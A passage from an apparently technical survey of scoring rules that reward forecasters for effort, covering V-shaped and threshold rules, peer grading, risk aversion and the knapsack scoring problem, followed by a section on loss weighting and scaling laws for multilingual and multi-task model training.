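| Power ℓ | Log | Quadratic (Brier) | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
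| 1 (absolute error) | 0.970 | 0.905 | 0.853 |
| 2 (squared error) | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.899 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.940 |
| 16 | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| 128 | 0.951 | 0.984 | 0.995 |

These small differences in error correspond to larger differences in payment. For squared error, the Brier score's typical error is about 6% above the minimum. Error falls slowly as payments rise, so the principal would have to scale the Brier score up by about 25% to close the gap. The log score would have to be scaled up by 4% and the spherical score by 53%.

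The log score does well here partly because of the common scale. A bend in G near p = 1/2 raises the curve all the way to the end, so it adds a lot to a perfect forecaster's average payment. Above 1/2, the amount added is proportional to (1 − p)², so a bend near p = 1 adds very little. The best rule for squared error therefore has more curvature near the ends, proportional to p^(1/3)/(1 − p) above 1/2 and the mirror image below. As ℓ grows, the best rule's curvature shifts towards the middle until the typical error is the same for every bias. An expert paid by that rule has little reason to work out whether a probability is 98% or 99%.

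### A single decision to work or not

Many forecasters can't gather evidence a little at a time. The student from the first section can either read the proof, which moves a belief of 0.7 to 0.5 or 0.9, or leave it unread. Li and colleagues study this all-or-nothing choice with payments between 0 and 1. They prove that the best expected-score function is a V whose two straight sides meet at the prior.

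Any convex curve G lies on or below the straight lines that join its point at the prior to its two ends, so replacing the curve with these lines never lowers the expected score at any posterior. It leaves the score at the prior unchanged. It also doesn't widen the range of payments, because the lines are no steeper than the curve is at its ends. The V formed by the lines is therefore at least as good as the curve.

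A poster by Li and colleagues describes the resulting rule as a two-way question. The course asks whether the probability that the staff will accept the proof is above or below 0.7, and scores the answer as follows.

| Student's answer | Staff accept the proof | Staff reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Below 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

Under the V-shaped rule, a student who hasn't read the proof expects a score of 0.3 from either answer. One who has read it expects 0.386 at a belief of 0.9 and 0.5 at a belief of 0.5, for an average of 0.443, so reading adds 0.143 to the expected score. Under the Brier score, with 1 added so that it lies between 0 and 1, reading adds only 0.04. If the effort of reading is equivalent to losing 0.1 points, the student reads under the V-shaped rule but not under the Brier score.

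In general, the V-shaped rule makes work worth

E[max(posterior − prior, 0)] / max(prior, 1 − prior),

which is 0.1/0.7 in this case. The designer needs to know the prior, but not the possible posteriors or the effort that reading takes. A course can estimate the prior from the staff's marks on other homework, and Li and colleagues show that using an estimate loses very little. The rule also pays most for correctly predicting the rarer outcome, so it rewards students for spotting uncommon mistakes.

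The main drawback is that the course gets less information from each answer. A student who believes 0.75 and one who believes 0.95 give the same answer and get the same score whatever the outcome. The rule is proper but not strictly proper. Mixing in a small amount of the Brier score makes the exact probability the unique best report and barely weakens the incentive for effort, though the student gains only slightly by stating the probability precisely. The next section discusses Li and colleagues' extension of the V-shaped rule to several estimates.

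### One rule for many possible settings

The V-shaped rule can reward work arbitrarily many times as much as the Brier score does. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and work moves the belief up or down by d with equal probability. The work is then worth d under the V-shaped rule and d² under the Brier score, so if d is 0.01, the V-shaped rule rewards it a hundred times as much. This is because the V rises in proportion to the distance from its tip, while a smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance and so rewards a small movement very little.

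But this works only if the tip is in the right place. If the tip is at 0.5 and a forecaster's belief moves from 0.6 to 0.59 or 0.61, the answer to the two-way question stays the same and the work earns nothing. A designer who doesn't know the prior must spread the curvature out, and the limit on payments means the slope of G can rise by at most 2 between p = 0 and p = 1. Among the intervals of width 2d that make up this range, at least one has a slope increase of no more than 4d. A forecaster who starts in the middle of that interval and moves by d gains at most 2d². The Brier score gives a gain of d² wherever the forecaster starts.

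Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a rule designed for a particular setting would make work worth c, the Brier score makes it worth at least c² in that setting. No single rule can guarantee more than 32c² across all settings with the same c. The Brier score is therefore within a constant factor of the best rule chosen without knowing the setting, though it can be far worse than the best rule for a known setting.

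Chen and Yu consider a designer who has only a list of the forecaster's possible priors and sources of evidence. They maximise the worst-case gain from working across the list, keeping the expected payment between 0 and 1. If the list has one entry, the best G is again a V, rising from 0 at the prior to 1 at both ends. For the student reading the proof, this raises the gain from 0.143 to 0.476. However, a student who answers "above 0.7" loses 2.33 if the staff reject the proof, and few courses could impose that penalty. If the list has several entries, a linear program finds a best G made of straight pieces.

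A different rule is best when a forecaster can keep collecting evidence indefinitely and each new piece moves the belief less than the last. Suppose the designer knows only that the variance of each movement is at least some small amount, and that this minimum is the same wherever the belief starts. By the curvature formula, the worst case is then wherever G is least curved, so the designer should make the lowest curvature as high as possible. Chen and Yu prove that the quadratic score does this, and that no other smooth rule does as well in the limit as the movements shrink to zero. For a yes/no event, its curve is G(p) = 4(p − 1/2)², which has a curvature of 8 everywhere. Any other curve with a curvature of at least 8 throughout would need an expected payment outside the permitted range.

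If the designer knows that the evidence consists of coin flips, the log score is best instead. A flip moves a belief p less when p is near 0 or 1. The variance of the movement is proportional to p(1 − p), so the gain from a flip is proportional to p(1 − p)G″(p). Under the log score, on this scale, that product is about 1.44 at every p. Under the quadratic score, it is 2 at p = 0.5 but only 0.16 at p = 0.02, so an expert who thinks heads very unlikely has little reason to flip again.

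This result also holds in the limit of many flips, and at each stage it does not cover beliefs extremely close to 0 or 1. Chen and Yu prove a narrower version for dice with more than two sides, in which the log score beats every rule whose curve stays smooth all the way to certainty, including the quadratic and spherical scores.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

These results assume that each extra point is worth the same to the forecaster. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead consider a forecaster who values a payment z at −e^(−θz), where a higher θ means more risk aversion. In one of their examples, a Brier score pays an analyst up to 100 for predicting whether a project will succeed. An analyst who believes the probability is 0.75 and reports it expects 81.25, but gets 43.75 if the project fails. Reporting 0.5 guarantees 75, which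 a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers.

A designer who knows θ can correct for this. The analyst wants to minimize the expected value of e^(−θs), where s is the payment, so honesty is optimal if the values of e^(−θs) come from the tangents of a concave curve, just as ordinary proper scores come from the tangents of a convex one. Liu and Saona prove that when effort is all-or-nothing and payments lie between 0 and 1, there is a best rule whose curve still bends only at the prior. Its payments depend only on the prior and θ.

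They also show how to convert a rule designed for a risk-neutral forecaster. The designer replaces each payment s with the certain sum that the risk-averse forecaster values as much as a lottery paying 1 with probability s. But two rules that are equally good for a risk-neutral forecaster may not be equally good after conversion. Suppose the course adds 0.57 to the student's payment whenever the staff accept the proof, regardless of the student's answer. For a risk-neutral student, reading is still worth 0.143. For a student with θ = ln 2, or about 0.69, reading is worth 0.168 if the course includes this addition before converting the rule and 0.127 if it leaves the addition out.

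This 0.168 is higher than the risk-neutral 0.143, so some risk aversion can strengthen the incentive to work, because information makes the payment safer as well as larger on average. In another example by Liu and Saona, the forecaster gets 1 for correctly calling an event with even odds, and research raises the chance of a correct call to 75%. The research is worth 0.25 to a risk-neutral forecaster and 0.263 to one with θ = ln 2. As θ grows without limit, the value of the research falls to zero, because an extremely risk-averse forecaster considers only the worst payment, which is 0 with or without research.

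If the designer doesn't know θ, the rule has to keep honesty optimal at every degree of risk aversion. Liu and Saona prove that only two kinds of rule do this, apart from some freedom in how to pay for reports of exactly 0 or 1. In the first kind, the payment doesn't depend on the report. The second kind pays one fixed amount if the outcome that the forecaster called more likely occurs, and a smaller fixed amount if it doesn't. Neither gives the forecaster a reason to state an exact probability.

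### Learning the rule by using it

A designer who doesn't know what effort costs or reveals may be able to find out by trying different rules. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2025) studies a manager who hires the same expert repeatedly. In each round, the manager announces a rule, and the expert picks one of K research methods, makes an observation and reports a belief. The manager then makes a decision, learns the truth and pays the expert. The manager wants to maximize profit, the value of the decision minus the payment.

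The manager can test a method only by offering a rule that makes the expert prefer it, and doesn't know in advance which rules will do that. The algorithm uses past rounds to estimate how the methods differ in cost and what beliefs each one produces. It then chooses the next rule by linear programming.

Siyu Chen and colleagues (2023) bounded the number of rounds a manager needs to find, with high probability, a rule whose profit is within ε of the best. Their bound is proportional to C³K⁶/ε³, where C is the number of possible observations and K is the number of methods. Wang and colleagues reduce this to MK/ε², where M is the number of distinct beliefs the expert might form and is at most KC. (Both bounds leave out logarithmic factors.) Doubling the number of methods therefore multiplies the new bound by at most 4, compared with 64 for the old one. A second bound is lower when the other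 methods are much worse than the best.

The algorithm requires the manager to see which method the expert used, though not what it cost. Wang and colleagues suggest that a company could do this by hosting the expert's survey on its own website. A course usually can't tell whether a student read the proof, so the algorithm doesn't carry over directly to peer grading. The expert must also know exactly what each method reveals and choose the most profitable one in every round.

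### Why the best rules differ

| Work | How effort produces information | Limit on payments | What the designer knows | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One choice, to work or not | Every payment | The prior | V-shaped, with its tip at the prior |
| Neyman | Any number of coin flips | Average payment to a perfect forecaster | That every bias is equally likely | Close to the log score for squared error |
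| Chen and Yu, general evidence | Endless small movements in belief | Expected payment | A minimum variance for each movement | Quadratic |
| Chen and Yu, coin flips | Endless coin flips | Expected payment | That the evidence is coin flips | Log |
| Liu and Saona | One choice, to work or not | Every payment | The prior and θ | A single bend at the prior, after conversion |

Each limit on payments also limits the total curvature of G, but each weights that curvature differently. Suppose G is symmetric around 1/2, and we add a small amount of curvature at some p above 1/2. If the limit applies to every payment, that curvature uses up the same amount of the limit wherever it is. If the limit applies to the expected payment, the amount is proportional to 1 − p, and under Neyman's scale it is proportional to (1 − p)². Neyman's scale therefore leaves the most room to reward precision about near-certain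 events. The log score's curvature grows so quickly near 0 and 1 that it would exceed any limit that applies to every payment.

How the designer should distribute this budget depends on what they know. A designer who knows the prior can put it all at that point. One who knows only that beliefs will move by some small amount has to spread it evenly. One who knows that the evidence is coin flips should put more of it where flips move beliefs least.

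How effort produces information matters just as much. Suppose an expert flips the coin of unknown bias under a V-shaped rule with its tip at 1/2 and payments between 0 and 1. The first flip moves the belief to 1/3 or 2/3 and raises the expected payment by 1/6, six times as much as under the Brier score. After a first head, the second flip moves the belief to either 3/4 or 1/2. Neither result gives the expert a reason to change the answer to the two-way question, so the second flip on its own adds nothing to the expected payment, whereas under the Brier score it adds 1/72.

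## Why adding bounded scores can weaken the incentive to work

When a course scores a single probability, a V-shaped rule with its tip at the prior gives the strongest incentive for a student who either works or doesn't. But a homework review usually contains several estimates, and the course can offer only a limited total number of points for them. If ten component scores share one point, each can change the total by at most a tenth of a point. Li and colleagues prove that sharing the points this way can remove most of the incentive to read the homework. They also find another way to combine the scores, under the same cap, that preserves much more of the incentive.

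### The peer-grading case

The problem came from the researchers' own teaching. *Mechanism Design for the Classroom* (Hartline, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes PeerPal, a peer-grading system for university courses. In the paper's example, 100 students work in pairs to produce 50 pieces of homework, and each student reviews three. The staff mark ten of the 50, and each student's three include one of those ten. For that piece, the system compares the student's mark r on each rubric element with the staff's mark θ, both between 0 and 1. The student's score is the average of 1 − (θ − r)² over the elements.

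If the staff's marks always lie between 0.6 and 1, a student can score at least 0.96 without opening the homework by reporting 0.8 every time. Predicting every mark perfectly would add at most 0.04, and only 0.013 on average if the marks were spread evenly over that range. As a quick fix, the instructors graded the reviews by hand.

There is little published evidence of what the students did. The talk calls standard scoring rules "horrible", and Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, refer to an "empirical failure" of the quadratic rule. Neither source gives figures for how long students spent on their reviews or compares their work under two rules. The talk includes a survey from an algorithms course in which 60% of students agreed that reviewing helped them learn the material, but that finding concerns peer grading in general. Zarkoob,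 d'Eon and colleagues share the worry about effort, and in *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference* they allow for students who report marks close to the class average without doing the work.

The calculation would also give 0.96 for a rubric with a single element. It shows that the quadratic score is weak when marks vary little. This problem is separate from averaging, and the argument against averaging is theoretical.

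### One reading, ten estimates

Li and colleagues consider a student whose only choice is whether to read the homework, and who may learn about all n estimates by reading it. In their main example, each estimate is a yes/no question with even odds. Reading reveals the answer to each question with probability 1/n, independently of the others, so the student learns one answer on average, regardless of n.

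Take n = 10, and suppose the course averages ten V-shaped scores, each of which pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A student who guesses everything expects 0.5. Each answer the student learns raises one component from an expected 0.5 to 1, which raises the average by 0.05. Since reading settles one question on average, it is worth 0.05. (If the course averaged Brier scores instead, it would be worth 0.025.)

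Now suppose the student chooses one question after reading, and the course scores only that one. A student who hasn't read the homework still expects 0.5. One who has learned at least one answer chooses that question and scores 1. The chance of learning at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so reading raises the expected score by about 0.33. If the effort of reading is equivalent to losing 0.1 points, the student reads under this rule but not when the course averages the scores.

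| Number of questions | Value of reading, average of all scores | Value of reading, student's chosen question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.32 |

The middle column is 1/(2n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The last column is ½(1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ), which never falls below ½(1 − 1/e), or about 0.316.

The stronger incentive depends on the student choosing the question after reading. If the course instead drew one question at random, the student would have learned its answer only a tenth of the time, and reading would again be worth 0.05. Li and colleagues point out that the same applies to spot checks. An instructor who scores only one of a student's reviews, picked at random, gives the same expected incentive as one who averages the scores for all of them.

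Adding scores weakens the incentive to read only when the total is capped and reading settles some but not all of the questions. If the course could offer a full point for each question, summing the ten scores would make reading worth 0.5, more than under the selection rule. If reading settled every question, averaging would make it worth 0.5 even under the cap, and selection would make it worth no more.

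### Scoring the most surprising estimate

Li and colleagues call the general version of this rule max-over-separate. The student reports on every estimate, and the course counts only the component with the highest expected score if those reports are correct. Letting the student choose one estimate and report only on that one is equivalent.

The rule is proper if each component is. An honest student is scored on the component worth most given their true beliefs. A false report can only lead the course to score a component worth less, or the same component on a worse report. The rule's expected-score function is the maximum of several convex functions, so it is convex too.

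When the base rates differ, the course first has to make the components comparable. It adds to each V-shaped score an amount that depends only on the outcome, so that a student who knows only the base rate expects 0.5 from every component. If the base rate μ is above one half, a student who now believes the probability is r expects to score |r − μ|/(2μ) above 0.5 on that component.

For the student from earlier sections, reading moves the probability for the proof from 0.7 to 0.5 or 0.9, for the answer from 0.9 to 0.8 or 1, and for the writing from 0.8 to 0.7 or 0.9. The gains are 0.143 for the proof, 0.056 for the answer and 0.063 for the writing. If the course averages the three scores, reading is worth 0.087. Under max-over-separate, the course always scores the proof, so reading is worth 0.143.

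As with a single estimate, the course needs only the base rates. Li and colleagues prove that an error of up to ε in these rates lowers the value of reading by at most 3ε. That guarantee is weak when the incentive is small, since an error of 0.05 could lower the value by as much as 0.15, more than the whole 0.143. The loss is smaller in this example, where reading is still worth 0.10 if the course puts the tip for the proof at 0.75 instead of 0.7.

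Max-over-separate gives the strongest incentive of any proper rule under the cap when every base rate is one half and the possible beliefs are spread symmetrically around it, as in the example with ten even-odds questions. In other cases it gives at least one eighth of the strongest possible incentive, even if the estimates are related. To prove this, Li and colleagues enlarge the problem until the base rates lie at its centre, where the rule is optimal. Making the distribution of beliefs symmetric loses at most a factor of two, and enlarging the range of possible marks loses at most a factor of four.

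This comparison covers only rules that score reports of the expected mark on each element. A rule that scored reports about combinations of marks might do better, and Li and colleagues leave open whether max-over-separate would stay within a constant factor of such a rule.

The same theorem limits the loss from averaging. The gains on the separate components are never negative, so their sum is at least the largest gain, and their average is at least 1/n of it. Averaging the right V-shaped scores therefore gives at least 1/(8n) of the best possible incentive. The example with n even-odds questions shows that the loss can grow in proportion to n.

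### What selection gives up

Under max-over-separate, a student who has found a clear mistake in the proof has no strict reason to report honestly on the answer or the writing. Any report on those gives the student the same score, as long as it doesn't look surprising enough to become the one the course scores. This is a problem for a system like PeerPal, which also uses students' marks to grade the homework.

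Mixing in a small share of a strictly proper score fixes the problem, as it does for a single estimate. One such score is the average of the Brier scores with 1 added to each. With a 5% share in the example with ten questions, reading is worth 0.311 instead of 0.326, and reporting honestly on all ten questions is strictly better than any other way of reporting.

However, the reward for honesty on the other nine is tiny. Misreporting one of them by 0.2 lowers the student's score by only 0.0002 points, so the slightest inconvenience could outweigh the reward. The mixture also gives little incentive to form a belief that takes separate effort. A student who already knows one answer, and could settle a second by a separate check, would gain 0.00125 points from checking. The mixture works in this model because one reading informs every belief.

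Selection also makes the grade a less reliable record of work. With ten questions, a student who reads nothing gets full marks half the time. Among students who read, 35% learn no answer and have to guess, so about 17% score zero. As a compromise, Wu and Hartline (2024) recommend in *Elicitation GPT* that the course group the estimates by topic, apply max-over-separate within each topic and average the results. With two groups of five questions, reading would be worth about 0.20, and a student who guessed would get full marks only a quarter of the time.

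Wu and Hartline tested rules of this kind on written reviews by 59 students in three courses. They used ChatGPT to turn each review into a list of points that the reviewer agreed with, disagreed with or did not mention, and scored the list against the instructor's own review. The resulting ranking of students matched the instructors' grades for the reviews better than scores based on the numerical marks did. It also matched the students' overall course grades better than the instructors' review grades did. But the researchers calculated these scores from existing reviews that instructors had graded by hand, so the study did not test whether students would work harder under the rules.

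### When each task takes its own effort

Hartline, Shan and colleagues study a student who chooses which of several tasks to work on. Each task is an independent yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Working on task i takes effort equivalent to cᵢ points and reveals the answer with probability pᵢ. Otherwise the student learns nothing. The instructor assigns a value to each task the student works on, whether or not the work reveals the answer, and wants to motivate work on the most valuable set of tasks possible using a total score between 0 and 1.

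If the instructor could watch the student work, this would be the knapsack problem, which asks how to pack the most valuable items under a weight limit. The instructor could list any set of tasks requiring a total effort of at most 1, and give the full point for finishing the list. Hartline and colleagues call the problem with hidden effort the knapsack scoring problem. In the version of their paper published in 2023, they also suggest applying it to outsourced computing, where a client pays a contractor to collect costly data and train a model.

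Hidden effort makes even one task much more expensive to reward. Suppose the instructor pays B for a correct answer, B/2 for "don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. A student who doesn't work expects B/2 either way. Work raises this to B with probability p, so it adds pB/2 to the expected score, and the student works only if that is at least c. The smallest sufficient budget is therefore

B = 2c/p.

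For a task with c = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the budget is 0.4, four times the cost of the work. One factor of two arises because a guess is right half the time, and the other because the work reveals nothing half the time.

Suppose there are many such tasks. An instructor who could see the work could motivate work on ten of them with one point. Adding up separate scores motivates work on only two, because each task needs 0.4 points. Hartline and colleagues propose two rules that can do better, for different kinds of tasks.

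### A sum with a floor and a ceiling

The first is the truncated separate scoring rule. The student starts at 0.5. Each correct answer adds a fixed amount, each wrong answer subtracts the same amount, and "don't know" changes nothing. The total cannot go below 0 or above 1.

A cut-off can remove the incentive to answer honestly, as the first section showed with a prize for a low Brier penalty. Starting the total at the midpoint between the floor and the ceiling prevents this. A guess is equally likely to raise or lower the total by the same amount, and answers the student has learned can only have raised it. The ceiling therefore reduces the gain from a lucky guess by at least as much as the floor reduces the loss from an unlucky one, so guessing never helps.

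The truncated rule works well when there are many tasks and each takes little effort relative to the chance of learning something. Suppose each task takes effort equivalent to c = 0.001 points and reveals the answer with probability p = 0.1. Each task alone needs a budget of 0.02, so a plain sum can motivate work on 50 tasks. Under the truncated rule, let each correct answer add 0.012. A student who works on 300 tasks learns about 30 answers and ends up with a score near 0.86. Reaching the ceiling takes 42 answers, which happens only about 2% of the time. One more task is therefore worth almost 0.0012 points, which is more than the effort it takes, so the student works on all 300.

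The instructor has offered 300 chances to gain 0.012 points, or 3.6 points in all, although the total can rise only half a point above the midpoint. This works because the luck on many small independent tasks mostly cancels out, so the student rarely hits the ceiling. With a few large scores, one or two successes could bring the total to the ceiling and leave no reward for further work.

On average, each task uses up only slightly more room under the ceiling than the effort it takes, so the instructor should choose tasks by value per unit of effort, starting with the highest. Hartline and colleagues prove that with a ceiling of 11, this rule can motivate a set of tasks at least as valuable as the best set an instructor with a ceiling of 1 could obtain by watching the work. Their version sets each score at 9/8 of the minimum needed to motivate the task, because there is a chance of up to 1/9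 that the ceiling will keep the score from counting in full.

### Full marks for enough correct answers

Some tasks take a lot of effort relative to the chance of learning anything. If c = 0.02 and p = 0.05, a single task needs a budget of 0.8. The student will learn few answers, so there is little luck to average out.

For such tasks, Hartline and colleagues use a threshold scoring rule. In its simplest form, the student gets 1 if they answer at least one question and all their answers are correct, 0.5 if they answer none, and 0 if any answer is wrong. With even odds, this is the same as letting the student choose one question.

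Under this rule, further work is worth something only if the student's other work reveals nothing. A task is still worthwhile if the chances of learning from the other tasks add up to no more than 1 − 2c/p, which is 0.2 here. This allows four other tasks, so the student works on five, while a plain sum could motivate only one. With c = 0.004 and p = 0.01, a single task still needs 2c/p = 0.8, but the threshold rule motivates 23 tasks and the plain sum still motivates only one. The gap grows without limit as p shrinks with c/p held fixed.

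The instructor should now choose tasks by their value divided by the probability that work reveals the answer. Between two equally valuable tasks that the rule can motivate, the instructor should prefer the one less likely to reveal its answer, because learning the answer to one task removes the reason to work on the rest.

The general rule requires η correct answers for full marks. A student whose k answers are all correct scores 1 if k is at least η and 1/2^(η−k) otherwise. Any wrong answer reduces the score to zero. Below the threshold, each extra correct answer doubles the score, so an even-odds guess has the same expected score as "don't know". The table applies this rule to the tasks with c = 0.1 and p = 0.5.

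| Correct answers needed for full marks | Score for doing nothing | Tasks the student works on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0 |

A higher threshold makes idleness less rewarding, which leaves more of the point to reward work. But if the threshold is too high, students give up because they are unlikely to reach it even if they work hard. The best threshold here motivates the student to do five tasks, compared with two under the plain sum and ten if the instructor could watch the student work.

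### How close the two rules come to the best

Hartline and colleagues prove that finding the best rule and set of tasks is NP-hard, even when the total value is just the sum of the tasks' values. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. The ordinary knapsack problem is also NP-hard, so the difficulty does not come only from hidden effort. Some cases, such as a course with a handful of tasks, may still be easy.

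For any set of tasks, the better of the two rules achieves at least 1/1091 of the value of the best rule with the same budget. An instructor can find the required settings efficiently if the total value is the sum of the tasks' values. If each extra task is worth less than the last, the efficient method may achieve less, by a further factor of up to about 1.6.

The number 1091 is the sum of four separate bounds, one for each group of tasks:

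| Budget needed for one task, 2c/p | Chance of learning, p | Contribution to the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/11 | Any | 11 |
| From 1/11 to just under 15/16 | Any | 1056 |
| At least 15/16 | At least 1/4 | 8 |
| At least 15/16 | Below 1/4 | 16 |

Nearly all of it comes from the middle range, where the proof uses a crude estimate. The tasks with c = 0.1 and p = 0.5 fall in that range, since each needs a budget of 0.4. For these tasks, a threshold of three motivated work on five, and even an instructor who could watch the work could get at most ten done. The rule therefore achieved at least half of the best possible value, far more than the theorem guarantees.

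The theorem establishes that the loss stays bounded however many tasks there are, which is not true of a plain sum. It doesn't predict how much of the possible value an instructor would get in a real course, and it doesn't guarantee that a truncated sum or a threshold will beat some other rule in a particular case. To compare the rules, the instructor would have to calculate the student's best response under each one, as in the examples above.

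### Working through the tasks in order

So far the student has chosen all the tasks in advance, but a real student usually finishes one before deciding whether to start another. Under a threshold of one, a student who works this way stops after learning the first answer, because there is nothing more to gain.

Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of the two rules still achieves at least 1/561 of the best value that a rule could obtain if the student had to choose tasks in advance. They assume only that the student never stops when one more task would raise the expected score enough to make up for the effort. The student doesn't have to plan perfectly, which might be computationally hard. For tasks with a low chance of learning, their proof uses a list of tasks whose probabilities of revealing an answer add up to at most 0.55. The student therefore has at least a 45% chance of learning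 nothing and finishing the whole list.

Deciding along the way can even lead to more work. With 20 tasks, c = 0.02, p = 0.05 and a threshold of one, a student who must choose in advance works on five tasks. A student who decides step by step and has learned nothing so far always gains 0.025 from one more task. This exceeds the cost, so the student continues until the first success, working on about 13 tasks on average.

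### What the results assume

In the model with separate tasks, the instructor must know how much effort each task takes and its chance of success. In a classroom these differ from student to student, and Hartline and colleagues leave that case open. The answers must also be independent with even odds, and work on one task must reveal nothing about another. Neither this model nor the earlier one with a single choice covers a student who reads a proof closely and thereby also learns whether the writing is clear. Combining the two models is another open problem.

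The assumption that work reveals either the whole answer or nothing matters a great deal. Wu and Hartline defend it for written reviews, arguing that reviewers support their points with evidence from the homework. But reading can also shift a belief without settling it, as with the proof in the earlier example.

Hartline and colleagues show that a score can motivate work on far fewer tasks when the evidence is only partial. Suppose each task takes effort equivalent to 0.0025 points. In one case, working on a task reveals the answer with probability 0.01. In the other, it always moves the student's belief from 0.5 to either 0.495 or 0.505. The two kinds of evidence are equally easy to reward on a single task. But with many tasks, a threshold of one motivates work on 69 in the first case, while no rule that awards at most one point in total can motivate work on more than four in the second.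 A student who does no work can invent reports of 0.495 and 0.505, and the outcomes of a few tasks will rarely show that the reports were invented.

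## Training experiments that vary the weights of the components

Training a neural network may not find the best division of its parameters derived in the second section. Researchers therefore test how much a component's weight matters by training many copies of a network with different component weights and measuring the loss on each component.

### How a weight steers training

The standard training method is gradient descent. Each step changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss. If the total is Σ wᵢLᵢ, the change is

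−η Σ wᵢ∇Lᵢ,

where ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which loss i rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. Tripling a component's weight triples its contribution to each step.

Suppose two tasks share one parameter θ, and their losses are θ² and (θ − 1)². With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, training settles at θ = 0.25, where the losses are about 0.06 and 0.56. With equal weights, it settles at θ = 0.5, where both losses are 0.25. The weights change the final losses here only because the tasks share a parameter. If each task had its own, training would bring both losses to zero for any positive weights, and the weights would affect only how fast each loss falls.

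Many projects set the weights by sampling instead of writing them into the formula. If each training example comes from task i with probability pᵢ, the average step is −η Σ pᵢ∇Lᵢ, the same as for a loss with weights pᵢ. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) note this equivalence in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* and add that sampling often works better in practice. "Scalarization" means training on a fixed weighted sum of losses. The two methods can differ when training is short, because it may end before the network has seen most of the examples from a rarely sampled task.

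### Translation models and the effective number of parameters

Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) made an early and unusually large set of measurements in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*. They trained over 200 translation models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. Most models learned two tasks, such as translating English into German and into Chinese. The first task's weight p, set by how often its examples were sampled, took nine values from 0 to 1. The loss was the negative log score for each word or part of a word in the translation. Each task had at least 600 million sentence pairs, and training ran almost until the losses stopped falling, so model size was the main limit on performance.

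For each task and weight, the loss on new sentences closely followed

L(N, p) = βₚN^(−α) + L∞,

where N is the number of parameters and L∞ is the loss that would remain at any size. Changing the weight changed the multiplier βₚ, but the exponent α and the remaining loss L∞ stayed the same within the uncertainty of the estimates. Doubling the size of a model therefore multiplied its removable loss, βₚN^(−α), by the same factor at every weight.

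Fernandes and colleagues convert these losses into a measure of capacity. The effective number of parameters for a task is the size of a model trained only on that task that would reach the same loss. Let β₁ be the multiplier for such a model. Setting βₚN^(−α) equal to β₁N_eff^(−α) gives

N_eff = (β₁/βₚ)^(1/α) · N.

Suppose α is 0.3 and the shared model's removable loss is 23% higher than that of a single-task model of the same size. The task then has an effective share, N_eff/N, of one half, because halving a single-task model would also raise its removable loss by 23%. This share depends on the task's weight but not on the model's size.

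For translation out of English, the effective share roughly equaled the weight. A model of size N with weight p on German did about as well as a model of size pN trained only on German. For example, a billion-parameter model with a weight of 0.3 would roughly match a German-only model with 300 million parameters. The result was about the same whether the second language was French or Chinese, although French is more closely related to German.

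At low weights, the shared models did better than this rule predicts. With a weight of 5% on German, the effective share was more than 15%. That figure is less certain than the others because the largest models hadn't finished learning tasks with such low weights, so Fernandes and colleagues had to project their losses after more training.

Translation into English gave a different result. When a model learned to translate both German and Chinese into English, a task with a weight of 5% had an effective share of more than 30%. Learning one task clearly helped with the other. This could be because both tasks produce English, or because networks can more easily share the parameters that process the source sentence. The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

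The single-task formula predicts the loss at any weight and size once the effective share at each weight is known. Formulas fitted to models with two tasks also predicted the losses of models that translated English into three languages.

### Later work on more languages and subjects

Larger studies find more sharing than the pN rule allows. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, report 774 training runs on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. These were language models, which predict the next word of a text instead of translating it. When a model learned K languages in equal proportions, the loss on each one followed

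L = L∞ + A·K^0.11/N^α + B·K^(−0.04)/D^β,

where D is the amount of text in that language. The positive exponent means that extra languages use up some capacity, and the negative one means that each language needs slightly less text of its own.

According to this formula, a model can go from one language to four without getting worse at the first if it has 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text. Each of the four languages therefore has an effective share of about 1/1.4, or 71%, compared with 25% under the pN rule.

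The larger studies also find that it matters which languages a model learns together. Longpre and colleagues gave pairs of languages a transfer score, which is zero if the second language neither helps nor hurts the first. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. The average was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, so languages that shared a script interfered less. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on text that was half Chinese. The rest was nearly all Spanish for one model and nearly all Japanese for the other. Japanese shares much of its vocabulary with Chinese, and the model trained on more Japanese did much better on Chinese.

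Cao and colleagues therefore replace the weight of a language with an effective weight, Θ = Σ pᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ measures how much language i helps with the target language. To predict the loss, they multiply a standard formula for size and data by Θ^(−γ). The estimates of φ hardly changed between models of 50 million and 243 million parameters, with a correlation of 0.999. These results agree with the 2023 study's finding that mixture and size act separately, but not with its finding that similarity between languages makes no difference. The 2023 study may have missed that effect because it compared only two pairings and each task had so much of its own data that related data could add little.

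It is also unclear whether the shares stay constant as models grow. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) trained small, medium and large models on the same mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. Going from small to large reduced the loss 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium for mathematics, and 4.3 times as much for general knowledge. The two ratios should have been similar if each subject's share of capacity had stayed constant and the subjects had similar exponents, so Li, Gu and Zhang conclude that the shares change with model size.

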